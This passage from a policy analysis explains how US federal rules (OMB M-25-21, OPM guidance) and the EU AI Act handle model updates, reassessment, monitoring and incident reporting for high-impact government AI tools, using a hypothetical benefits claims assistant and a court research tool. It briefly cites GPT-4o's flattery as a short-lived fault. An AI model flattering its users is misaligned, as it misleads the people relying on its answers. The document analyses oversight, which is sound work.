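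Before deploying a high-impact tool, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model can query the service and observe the answers, which is how a regression suite works. It can also give the vendor test data and get results back, but only for cases the agency is willing to share. M-25-21 separately recommends checking that vendors do not train on test data.

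The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The assessment must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and requirements for reassessment after significant modifications. OMB lets each agency decide what to require after a modification, which could range from a paragraph written by an engineer to a test of 690 cases on both versions and a new signature from the official.

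OMB sets no deadline for this reassessment. Its table of deadlines mentions significant modifications only once, in a requirement that agencies report certain decisions about high-impact status and waivers annually and 30 days after such a change. The duty to test before deployment applies to a use of AI, not to each version of a model. An agency could therefore argue that replacing the model in a running tool is not a new deployment, and wait until after the switch to reassess it. That would defeat much of the purpose of testing, but the text does not rule it out.

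Monitoring is the main protection against unannounced updates. The agency must design it to detect changes to the system after deployment, as well as changes in the data or the context of use, so the agency cannot rely only on the vendor's announcements. However, OMB requires testing and periodic human review only "where feasible" and does not say how often. Running a regression suite through the live tool every week would satisfy the requirement. An annual test would probably miss a short-lived fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

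Agencies must give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". They can use their existing appeals process. If a claimant's proposed decision changed after an update, the review is useful only if the reviewer reads the original documents. A reviewer who opens the file in the same assistant may get the same summary, which omits the daughter's letter.

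Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact uses comply with the minimum practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. An updated tool that has missed the reassessment set out in its impact assessment should therefore not stay in use. The agency also needs a plan for stopping a tool that performs badly and, where practicable, a fail-safe. For the claims assistant, that could mean rolling back the update or returning to reading files by hand.

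### Which updates count as significant modifications?

An update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context in which people use it, is a significant modification if it meaningfully alters the application's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading to users, overseers or the people affected. Improvements can count, so in this respect the definition is broader than the seven-day notice in GSA's contract clause, which covers only harmful changes.

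**A minor version** may or may not require a new assessment. Suppose the impact assessment reports that the claims assistant applied the spoken-help ruling correctly in 48 of 50 test files. If a minor new version gets 47 right, the assessment still describes the tool fairly, but if it gets only 20 right, the assessment would badly mislead anyone relying on it. An agency can't tell from the version number whether it must reassess the tool, so it has to test the new version.

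A new model generation is more likely to qualify, even if its overall accuracy is the same. It may read whole files where the old model read summaries, and it may fail on different cases. Caseworkers who had learned to look for letters the old model missed would be checking for the wrong fault. If many individual outcomes have flipped in both directions, the agency can't rely on equal accuracy to argue that the impact is unchanged.

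**A vendor swap** almost always qualifies, because the existing documentation and tests cover the previous vendor's model. When the State Department replaced Claude with GPT-4.1 in StateChat, for example, any staff guidance that gave the tool's knowledge cutoff would have become wrong. But StateChat does not decide claims, so it is probably not high-impact and the duty to reassess probably did not apply.

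A change in the law may also count, because the definition includes the context of use. After the September 2024 ruling, test results scored under the old understanding of "help" no longer showed whether the assistant's answers were correct.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), OMB's earlier memorandum M-24-10, which used two categories. Rights-impacting AI was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on a particular person's or organisation's rights, opportunities or access to services. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect people's safety, the environment or critical infrastructure. M-25-21 merged the two into a single category, high-impact AI. It kept the definition of significant modification almost word for word but requires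 agencies to do less when one occurs.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| After a significant modification | Human review, including new real-world tests; other practices updated or repeated as appropriate | Reassessment under requirements the agency writes |
| Regular human review | At least once a year | Periodic, with no set interval |
| Ongoing monitoring | Declining function and changes in the effect on rights and safety | Adverse impacts, and changes to the system, its data or its context |
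| Introducing updates | Gradually, where possible | No equivalent |
| Telling people about an adverse AI-assisted decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | No equivalent |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required when appropriate |

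The most important loss for change control is the explicit duty to retest in real-world conditions. The loss of individual notice also matters, because claimants who do not know that AI contributed to a refusal have little reason to ask whether the model had changed. However, even the 2024 notice did not have to name the model version. M-24-10 also required agencies to check whether a tool's performance differed significantly between demographic groups. The newer impact assessment covers civil rights and unlawful discrimination but does not require that comparison.

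The monitoring wording in M-25-21 is in one respect stronger than in M-24-10, because it includes changes after deployment in the monitoring of all high-impact AI. M-24-10 mentioned such changes only in its rule on discrimination by rights-impacting AI. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment. Langevin is right that the review schedule is looser, but M-25-21 still requires ongoing monitoring.

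OMB has since added to these rules without changing the high-impact scheme. In December 2025, it told agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in contracts for language models (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, M-26-04). In a footnote, OMB said agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features or components. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

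### How a tool can fall outside these duties

Agencies most often avoid these requirements by deciding that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained how it applies this test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). An output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work, so that the official's own judgment justifies the decision.

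Even with an official's formal approval, OPM would treat a hiring tool as high-impact if the official merely repeats the AI's reasons for rejecting an applicant without checking them against the application. It would do the same if nobody can trace the tool's score back to the applicant's answers and the agency's criteria. OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but they concern only hiring and are not official OMB determinations. M-25-21 prevails where they conflict with it.

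By the same reasoning, the claims assistant would probably be high-impact in an office where caseworkers read only its summary before deciding, but probably not in one where they read the medical reports and the daughter's letter. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how staff use the tool, which can change with an update. If a new model writes more convincing summaries, caseworkers may stop opening the original documents. The tool would then have become high-impact, but the agency's paperwork would still list it as not high-impact.

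OPM's sample wording for these determinations partly deals with this by committing the agency to revisit a determination after a material change to the tool, or if audits show that the human checks are not working. Agencies do not have to use it.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still avoid the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). He called support for evaluating individual applicants the most striking example. OPM made the opposite complaint in *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, saying that other agencies were being "overly cautious" in reading the standard. Under the 2024 memorandum, the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. That wording better covers a persuasive summary, although an agency's chief AI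 officer could still rebut the presumption by showing that the output was not a principal basis for the outcome.

Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB does not say how large or long a pilot can be. But the exemption is for "a proposed AI use case", so it fits poorly when an agency puts a new model into a tool that already handles live claims. The agency should still have to reassess an update even if it calls the limited release a pilot.

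Finally, the chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risks or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with 60 days to replace a retiring model might argue that full testing would interrupt payments. The wording of this standard is almost identical to that in M-24-10, although Langevin considers the new standard more permissive. Both memoranda require agencies to reassess waivers after significant changes in the conditions or context of use, but neither mentions changes to the model in that provision. OPM's sample waiver does mention them, and it also requires reassessment at least once a year.

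### Compliance since April 2026

Agencies' compliance since the deadline has been uneven. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and looked at published AI inventories. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and monitoring protocols were still in progress. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

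The Department of Energy instead moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may have been correct, since general office assistants and records systems aren't necessarily used to decide anyone's rights. Waivers were rare. The one FedScoop describes, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, excused a document search tool from independent review even though the Department of Energy had classed it as not high-impact.

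The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had posted no update by then. These departments handle many of the immigration and health decisions on OMB's list, so the gap is large. In January, FedScoop had reported that immigration officers were using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, while its impact assessment was unfinished.

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) counts more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. The department had moved a licence plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted the information about its safeguards. It also downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explaining why. The update lists a high-impact translation tool used in immigration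 interviews as operating since June 2025, although the previous version listed it as not yet deployed. An unnoticed model change in such a tool could alter an applicant's account before any official evaluates it.

Outside audits add little on this point. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that OMB's guidance addressed only two of ten privacy challenges experts identified, according to HSToday's *GAO*. In the inventories, agencies report on their own compliance. FedScoop's reports on the inventories mention no agency that reassessed a tool because its model had changed, even though the order to stop using Anthropic's products required agencies to replace models that year.

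## When is a model update a substantial modification under the EU AI Act?

A model update is a substantial modification if the tool's provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the tool's compliance with the Act or changes the tool's intended purpose. The provider is the party that puts a tool on the market or into service under its own name. A conformity assessment shows that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and the provider must repeat it after a substantial modification. The rule applies only to high-risk tools, and it is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an otherwise unchanged tool counts as a substantial modification.

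### Which tools are high-risk, and from when?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and helping authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications. The list also includes some law enforcement tools that evaluate evidence or the risk of reoffending. It covers tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A tool that helps with either task is covered, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May.

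The draft separates finding legal material from reasoning about a case.

| Court tool | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments from the facts and submissions | Yes |
| Reads the facts of a case, suggests precedents and explains how they apply | Yes |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | No |
| Transcribes hearings | No, though this could change if it also selects the key arguments |
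| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | No, unless it also recommends whether a claim is admissible |
| Proofreads a finished judgment | No |

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed tool that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant provisions and internal guidelines could count as preparatory, but a tool that recommends an outcome in a particular case could not. The claims assistant would therefore be high-risk in an EU country. Splitting it into one program that summarises and another that proposes would not change this, because the Commission would assess the two together.

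A tool that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health or economic situation. An assistant probably does this when it judges whether a claimant can cook. Adding a human reviewer does not make a tool exempt either, although under the US test an official's independent review can keep a tool out of the high-impact category.

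Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasons and register the tool in an EU database. An exempt tool needs no conformity assessment, so the rule on substantial modification does not apply to it. However, an update can end the exemption. For example, a company that adds recommendations on admissibility to a tool that sorts claims must then treat the tool as high-risk.

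These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. In the recitals to the final text, the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

### The definition, element by element

The first condition for a substantial modification under Article 3(23) is that the AI system changes after it has been placed on the market or put into service. The system is the whole tool, so changes outside the model's weights can also count. CERRE suggests that guidance should cover changes to the model, data sources, system instructions, filters and other safeguards, and human oversight. Rebuilding the claims assistant's document search could therefore be a substantial modification even if the model stayed the same.

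The definition of substantial modification does not specify who has to make the change. An unannounced update by the model vendor could therefore meet it, although the tool's provider cannot reassess a change it has not noticed. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make a model vendor the provider of a court tool it does not know about, which lawmakers probably did not intend. A more useful rule in the same article requires the tool's provider and the company supplying the model to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. Advance notice of model changes would fit well in that agreement.

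The change must also be one that the provider did not foresee or plan for in its initial conformity assessment. For biometric tools, an outside body must sometimes take part in that assessment. For court and benefits tools, the provider does it alone, checking its own quality management, technical documentation and development process. The provider therefore both writes and approves the list of planned changes. A national authority may examine the list later, but nobody outside the company has to see it first.

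Finally, the change must have one of two effects, one of which is to affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The Act uses the word "affected" rather than "reduced", so even a large improvement might count. CERRE interprets the term using the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, where the test is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. On that reading, an update that only makes the tool more accurate would not qualify.

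The provider's own test results are the obvious place to look for an effect on compliance. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the technical documentation must give the tool's accuracy both overall and for specific groups of people. Suppose the claims assistant's documentation gives 96 percent accuracy for people who need spoken help. If a new version scores 70 percent for them, the update has affected compliance even if overall accuracy has risen.

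An update can also be a substantial modification if it changes the intended purpose, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A more capable model does not change that purpose by itself. According to CERRE, a shift from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial, but an expansion within one listed use is harder to judge.

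If a change meets the whole definition, the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, even if the only user is the court or agency that already has the tool. CERRE notes that under the Blue Guide, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. The modified tool counts as a new system, so the provider must test it before it goes into service. US federal policy does not specify when the testing must happen.

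### Planning for a change in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance. The provider has to describe these changes in detail in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the tool compliant. But the exception covers only systems "that continue to learn" after release. A rented language model usually does not learn in this sense, because its weights stay fixed until the vendor replaces them.

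A provider that wants to plan for a new model therefore has to rely on the definition of substantial modification itself, which excludes foreseen and planned changes to any kind of system. It is uncertain whether this exclusion covers replacing the model entirely, and the answer probably depends on how specific the plan is.

A specific plan for the claims assistant might permit a move to the same vendor's next version on three conditions. The new version must be at most three percentage points less accurate overall, apply the spoken-help ruling correctly in at least 48 of 50 test files, and never give a deadline that is too late in 3,000 test cases. An official could check each condition. A plan stating only that the provider may replace the language model from time to time would cover every swap but set no limits on what the provider could swap in.

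Even a good plan can miss effects on other tools. In CERRE's hospital example, a plan of this kind covered the recalibration of the risk score, but the recalibrated score still disrupted another vendor's alarms. A provider should therefore list the systems that use its tool's output and test those connections too.

### CERRE's unanswered case

In a paper for CERRE, Daniel Schnurr considers a retailer that screens job applications with a high-risk tool. The vendor replaces the tool's underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects its accuracy. Schnurr writes that whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether such an update was foreseen in the original assessment and whether the Act's allowance for continued learning covers it. He leaves the question open and asks the Commission's AI Office to clarify it.

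He suggests that the guidance include general criteria and lists of changes that do and do not qualify. EU guidance on medical device software already has such examples and a flowchart.

The Commission appears not to have issued its guidelines on substantial modification by early December 2026. CERRE described them as forthcoming in June, and the Commission's page *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among those it is preparing.

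The paper appeared in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that these members bear no responsibility for its contents. The paper recommends keeping routine updates out of the rule, and companies that sell or use frequently updated AI have an interest in that outcome. Readers can easily check its account of the legal uncertainty against the Act, so the companies' involvement matters more for the recommendation than for the analysis.

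### Four changes to a judicial research tool

Suppose a company sells courts a tool that reads the facts of a case, suggests precedents and explains how they apply. Its conformity assessment covers one dated model version. Its plan allows newer versions from the same vendor if they pass the original tests, including separate tests for each major legal rule. Until the Commission issues its guidance, the answers that follow are only inferences from the Act's text.

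If a minor version passes all the tests, it is probably not a substantial modification, because the provider planned for it and the tool still performs as documented. A version that failed a whole group of cases, as GPT-4.1 did under the Wyoming rule, would not be exempt just because its version number was small. It would fall outside the plan and clearly affect the tool's accuracy.

A new model generation is more likely to qualify as a substantial modification, even with good test scores. It might run its own searches, which the original assessment would not have tested, and the provider's instructions for human oversight might be out of date. The provider may also start advertising the tool as able to draft the reasoning of a judgment. CERRE calls this kind of expansion ambiguous, because research and drafting belong to the same listed use. The difference is large for a court, because the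 judge's job would change from reading suggested precedents to editing a finished draft.

A vendor swap is the most likely of the three changes to count as a substantial modification. The plan does not cover it, and most of the test evidence concerns a model that is no longer in the tool. The intended purpose may be the same, but the provider has little basis for claiming that compliance is unaffected until it has repeated most of the tests, which is much of the work of a new assessment. A provider could avoid this by testing a second company's model during the initial assessment and naming it in the plan as a standby.

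A court that changes the tool's instructions could become the provider. Telling the tool to quote a rule before applying it should be harmless. A CERRE paper discusses a harder case, in which an employer adjusts the scoring weights of its screening tool through settings that the vendor supplied. This may change the risks without changing the code or training data, and the paper leaves open whether it is a substantial modification. A court would be safest if the provider's documentation stated which instructions users may edit and within what limits.

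Suppose instead that the court bought a plain search tool and instructed it to recommend how each case should end. That would give the tool a high-risk purpose, and Article 25 would make the court the provider of a high-risk system. The court would take over the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, which few courts have the staff to carry out.

The original provider would then have to cooperate. The Omnibus added that this includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A court should check the terms for such a restriction before it edits any instructions.

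This problem is harder to notice with general assistants. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer gives all staff the same chatbot, and the personnel department starts using it to compare job candidates. CERRE finds it unclear whether this everyday use changes the system's purpose enough to make the employer a provider. The same question arises when a judge uses an office chatbot to weigh evidence, even if the court never decided to deploy a judicial tool.

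### Too low a threshold or too broad a plan

If almost every update counted as substantial, providers would have a reason to postpone improvements. A court might keep using a model that misapplies a rule because correcting the model would require a new assessment. Few tool builders could reassess a product every time a vendor released a new model. CERRE also warns that a low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose could turn many ordinary users of general chatbots into providers.

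If almost no updates counted as substantial modifications, the initial assessment would soon no longer describe the tool in use. Providers can cause this themselves, because they make what CERRE calls a "strategic choice" about how broadly to define the assessment. Small losses of accuracy can also add up, even if each update stays within the plan. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has become substantial, but notes that this would add work for providers.

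Such checks seem worth the effort for courts and benefits agencies because no outside body reviews the provider's plan in advance. The Commission can require outside assessment for these tools, but only by adopting further legislation. Meanwhile, a buyer can use the technical documentation, which must describe relevant changes over the tool's lifetime, not just substantial ones. A court could make access to that description and to the change plan a condition of purchase.

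### Tools already in use by December 2027

Article 111 gives older tools a grace period. If a high-risk tool is on the market or in service before December 2, 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly after that date. The final text of the Omnibus links this cutoff to the new starting date for those duties. In June, Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* still gave August 2, 2026 as the cutoff, which would have excluded tools launched during the postponement.

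The Council of the EU text explains that the period covers a "type and model" of AI system, much like a model of car. If one court had the tool before the deadline, the provider can keep selling it to other courts as long as its design stays the same. After a significant change, the provider must comply in full, including by carrying out a conformity assessment.

The Act's recitals treat a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older tool may never have had a conformity assessment, and without one its provider has no list of planned changes to rely on. Replacing the model could therefore end an older tool's grace period, even if an approved plan would have covered the same replacement in a newer tool.

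For tools intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on August 2, 2030, even if the tool has not changed. Providers and deployers must have taken the steps needed to comply by then. A tool built on a rented model and launched in November 2027 would have to keep the same model for 33 months to reach that date unchanged, but the longest lifetime among the recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models was about 29 months. Most such tools will probably need at least one new model before the deadline, and each provider will have to decide whether that replacement is a significant change.

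## Who must monitor the system after deployment under the EU AI Act?

The company that sells a high-risk tool under its own name and the court or agency that uses it must both monitor it for as long as it is in use. The company behind the language model must supply documentation, but the Act does not expressly require it to warn anyone before changing the model. A sudden failure should lead to suspension, correction and a report within days, but a slow shift in outcomes may lead to none of these because each duty depends on somebody noticing a problem.

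Suppose an EU benefits agency uses the claims assistant in 2028. Under the Act, the company that sells the assistant is the provider and the agency is the deployer. On March 6, the provider moves the assistant to a newer model version, a change planned for in the conformity assessment. The new version passes the planned tests, which contained only typed evidence. On real files, it often leaves handwritten letters from relatives out of its summaries.

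### What the provider must watch

In the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its lifetime, so the provider cannot simply wait for complaints. The data must show whether the tool still meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems, which would cover a recalibrated risk score that disrupts another vendor's alarms.

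The provider describes all this in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Act requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but does not specify what to count or how often. Under a good plan, the provider of the claims assistant would track refusals by type of claim, corrections by caseworkers and the results of appeals, and compare them before and after each version change. If the provider also broke the figures down by type of evidence, it might spot the problem with handwritten letters within weeks.

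The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The plan itself is still compulsory. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explain that providers will have more freedom to fit monitoring to their organisation. Providers may have little time to use the guidance, since the high-risk duties for court and benefits tools begin three months after that deadline. Without a binding template, a court choosing between two products may also find their plans hard to compare.

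Harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical specifications, should eventually help because a company that follows one can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission has requested standards for the high-risk requirements and is preparing interim guidelines where the delays are worst. In June 2026, the recitals to the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed.

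The postponement to December 2027 covers Articles 20, 26 and 27, but not Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives August 2, 2026 as the start of incident reporting, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for AI in certain regulated products. The earlier date probably makes little difference to courts, because the rule that classifies their tools as high-risk does not apply until December 2027 either, and tools launched before then have their grace period.

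### What the court or agency must watch

Article 26 requires deployers to use the tool according to the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent, trained people, and monitor how the tool operates "on the basis of the instructions for use". If those instructions tell caseworkers only to "review outputs carefully", the agency can follow them and still miss the handwritten letters. Before buying, an agency should ask for instructions that name the figures to track and the checks to make after each update.

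A public body must also assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Under Article 27, the assessment describes who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee the tool, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. If the agency considers any of this out of date, it must take steps to update it. A new model version could easily change the risks, and certainly would if it started omitting handwritten evidence. However, the Act sets no deadline for the update and does not clearly require the agency to send it to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that received the original assessment.

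The Omnibus lets agencies reuse or refer to parts of their data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but an agency that copies an old description of the tool may also copy statements that were true only of the previous model.

Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk tool in an EU database, and may not use a tool that its provider has not registered. The entry includes a summary of the fundamental rights assessment, so the agency may have to revise both the assessment and the entry. The agency must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk tool to help decide their claims, but it does not have to tell them that the model changed on March 6.

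### Suspending, correcting and reporting

On March 27, the agency's appeals staff notice several refusals that ignore a relative's letter. They prepare 50 test files with handwritten letters from people who qualify, and the tool proposes refusing 15 of them. The agency now has good reason to think that the tool presents a risk, which in the Act means roughly more danger to health, safety or fundamental rights than is acceptable given the tool's purpose. It must suspend use of the tool and inform the authority and the provider or distributor, even if nobody has yet shown that a claimant suffered serious harm.

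Some duties apply only to serious incidents, which include breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. The time limits in the table come from the Act, except the 24-hour limit, which comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

| What happens | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The tool may present a risk | Deployer suspends use and informs the provider or distributor and the authority | Without undue delay |
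| The tool no longer complies with the Act | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it, and informs deployers | Immediately |
| The deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer informs the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately, meaning within 24 hours |
| A serious incident occurs | Provider reports it to the authority | At most 15 days after becoming aware of it |
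| Someone dies | Provider reports it | At most 10 days |
| A serious incident is also a widespread infringement, affecting people in several EU countries | Provider reports it | At most 2 days |
| The authority receives a report | Authority takes appropriate measures | Within 7 days |

If the agency recognises a serious incident on March 27, the provider must report it by April 11 at the latest. An agency that decides 50,000 claims a year would decide about 2,050 in those 15 days, so suspending the system protects claimants much better than the report does. A provider that does not answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable under the draft guidance, and the agency must then take over its reporting duties.

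Article 20 requires the provider to bring the assistant back into compliance immediately, and the quickest way may be to restore the old model version. But Article 73 forbids a provider investigating a serious incident from altering the assistant in ways that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the possible alterations. The provider should therefore notify the authority, save the faulty configuration and then roll back. If it rents the model, it may also need the vendor to keep the faulty version available for the investigation.

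If one company developed both the model and the benefits assistant, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company and receives its incident reports. If the assistant's provider uses another company's model, as here, a national authority does this instead. National authorities also supervise tools for the administration of justice, whoever built the model. Each country must assign these tools to its data protection authority or a similarly independent body.

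### What the model company owes the tool's provider

The model's developer is usually not the provider of the court's tool, so Article 72 does not require it to monitor how the tool performs. But the tool's provider cannot monitor it properly without knowing when the model changes.

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the model company and the tool's provider is the obvious place to settle this. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies the article covers and made breaches punishable by fines. The article does not mention notice of a new version, but the agreement must cover whatever information the tool's provider needs to comply fully with the Act, and there is a strong argument that this includes such notice. A model company could reply that the article's standard is the state of the art, which is to publish release notes and leave customers to read them.

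Article 53 entitles the tool's provider to some information without having to negotiate for it. A company that offers a general-purpose model must document its capabilities and limitations well enough for businesses that build on it to meet their own obligations. It must also keep this documentation up to date and make it available to them. Some open-source models are exempt. The article is already in force, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

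A new version should therefore come with updated documentation, but Article 53 does not set a notice period or require the company to contact each customer. It is also unclear whether the company must update the documentation when it changes filters, routing or sampling settings but keeps the same weights. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office rather than to businesses using the model.

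If the provider of the claims assistant cannot get advance notice by contract, its monitoring plan has to include regular tests, because the model may change without warning.

### A slow shift that no single user notices

Now suppose that, over a year, the provider adjusts the assistant's instructions, changes its search settings and adopts two minor model versions. Each change passes its tests, and the assistant never fails suddenly. The agency still decides 50,000 claims a year, but its refusal rate rises by half a percentage point a month, from 30 to 36 percent, which results in about 1,625 extra refusals over the year.

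A caseworker who decides 40 claims a month would go from 12 refusals to about 14 and have no reason for suspicion. A manager who compared each month with the one before would also miss the shift, because the rate typically changes by about one point from month to month by chance alone. But the rate would be two points above a fixed baseline from before the first change by the fourth month, and six points above it by the twelfth.

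The agency would then have to find out whether the tool, the claimants or the law had changed, and no single party has all the evidence.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Court or agency | Files, final decisions and appeals | When the provider or model company changed something |
| Tool's provider | Its own changes, test results and other customers' complaints | Final decisions and appeals, unless customers share them |
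| Model company | Changes to weights, filters and servers | What an answer meant for a claimant |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and test data it asks for | Regular figures on outcomes |

The provider is best placed to combine this evidence, especially if it serves many small courts that each have too little data to show a trend. But under the Act, deployers "may" supply data for Article 72 and must inform providers only "where relevant". The Act does not clearly require an agency to send refusal rates every month, so the contract should require it.

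The shift could count as a serious incident. The European Commission treats a significant drop in accuracy, or a failure to achieve the performance stated in the technical documentation, as an incident or malfunction. The harm can be indirect, as when a bank refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. The assistant could therefore still count as an indirect cause of a wrongful refusal even if a caseworker made the final decision.

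It is harder to show a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, because wrongly refusing a benefit under national law is not necessarily such a breach. The case would be stronger if the extra refusals fell mainly on people with a particular disability or ethnic background. The draft guidance also limits the duty to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", but gives no number. More than 1,600 wrongful refusals might qualify, though a single refusal probably would not. Even if they did, the 15 days would not begin until someone became aware of the incident, which nobody has in this example.

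The broader duty to act on a risk is more useful here. Once the agency sees the six-point rise and its tests show that the assistant is causing wrongful refusals, it may have to suspend the assistant, even if lawyers are still debating whether a serious incident has occurred. But this duty also applies only after someone has compared the figures.

Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights may be able to help. Under the amended Article 77, they can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents created under the Act. But those documents may not show the pattern if nobody has recorded outcomes by type of claim.

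### What a court can monitor without exposing its files

A court has to be more careful than a benefits agency about what it shares. Its files may be sealed, and figures on how often a judge follows a tool's suggestions could reveal how that judge deliberates. Articles 26 and 72 exempt sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities from their monitoring duties, but contain no similar exemption for courts. However, under Article 74, market surveillance must not affect judicial independence or interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. Courts also remain bound by data protection law and their own secrecy rules.

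Much of the useful monitoring can be done without real case files. Court staff can run invented cases through the live tool each week and share the results with the provider. If a judge finds an error in a sealed case, staff can reproduce it in an invented file with the same legal issue but different people and facts. Published judgments and appeal results can show whether outcomes are changing.

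The court can also send monthly totals, such as the number of wrong citations or omitted documents, if it leaves out judges' names and combines categories with few cases. Records of which suggestions a judge accepted should stay inside the court, and it may be better not to create them. A national court administration could pool totals from many courts, which would help it detect slow shifts and make individual judges harder to identify.

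Such totals are less informative than full files. A provider that sees only a rise in omitted documents will not know whether poor scanning, the document search or the model caused it. The invented files therefore matter most, because the provider can run them repeatedly while changing one part of the tool at a time.

### Too heavy or too weak?

EU lawmakers have partly accepted that the duties are too heavy. The recitals to the Omnibus describe the burden of complying with the Act as "heavier than expected". The Omnibus postpones the duties and lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest companies. But a small company that sells research software to courts still has to write a monitoring plan, negotiate with a much larger model company and be ready to investigate incidents.

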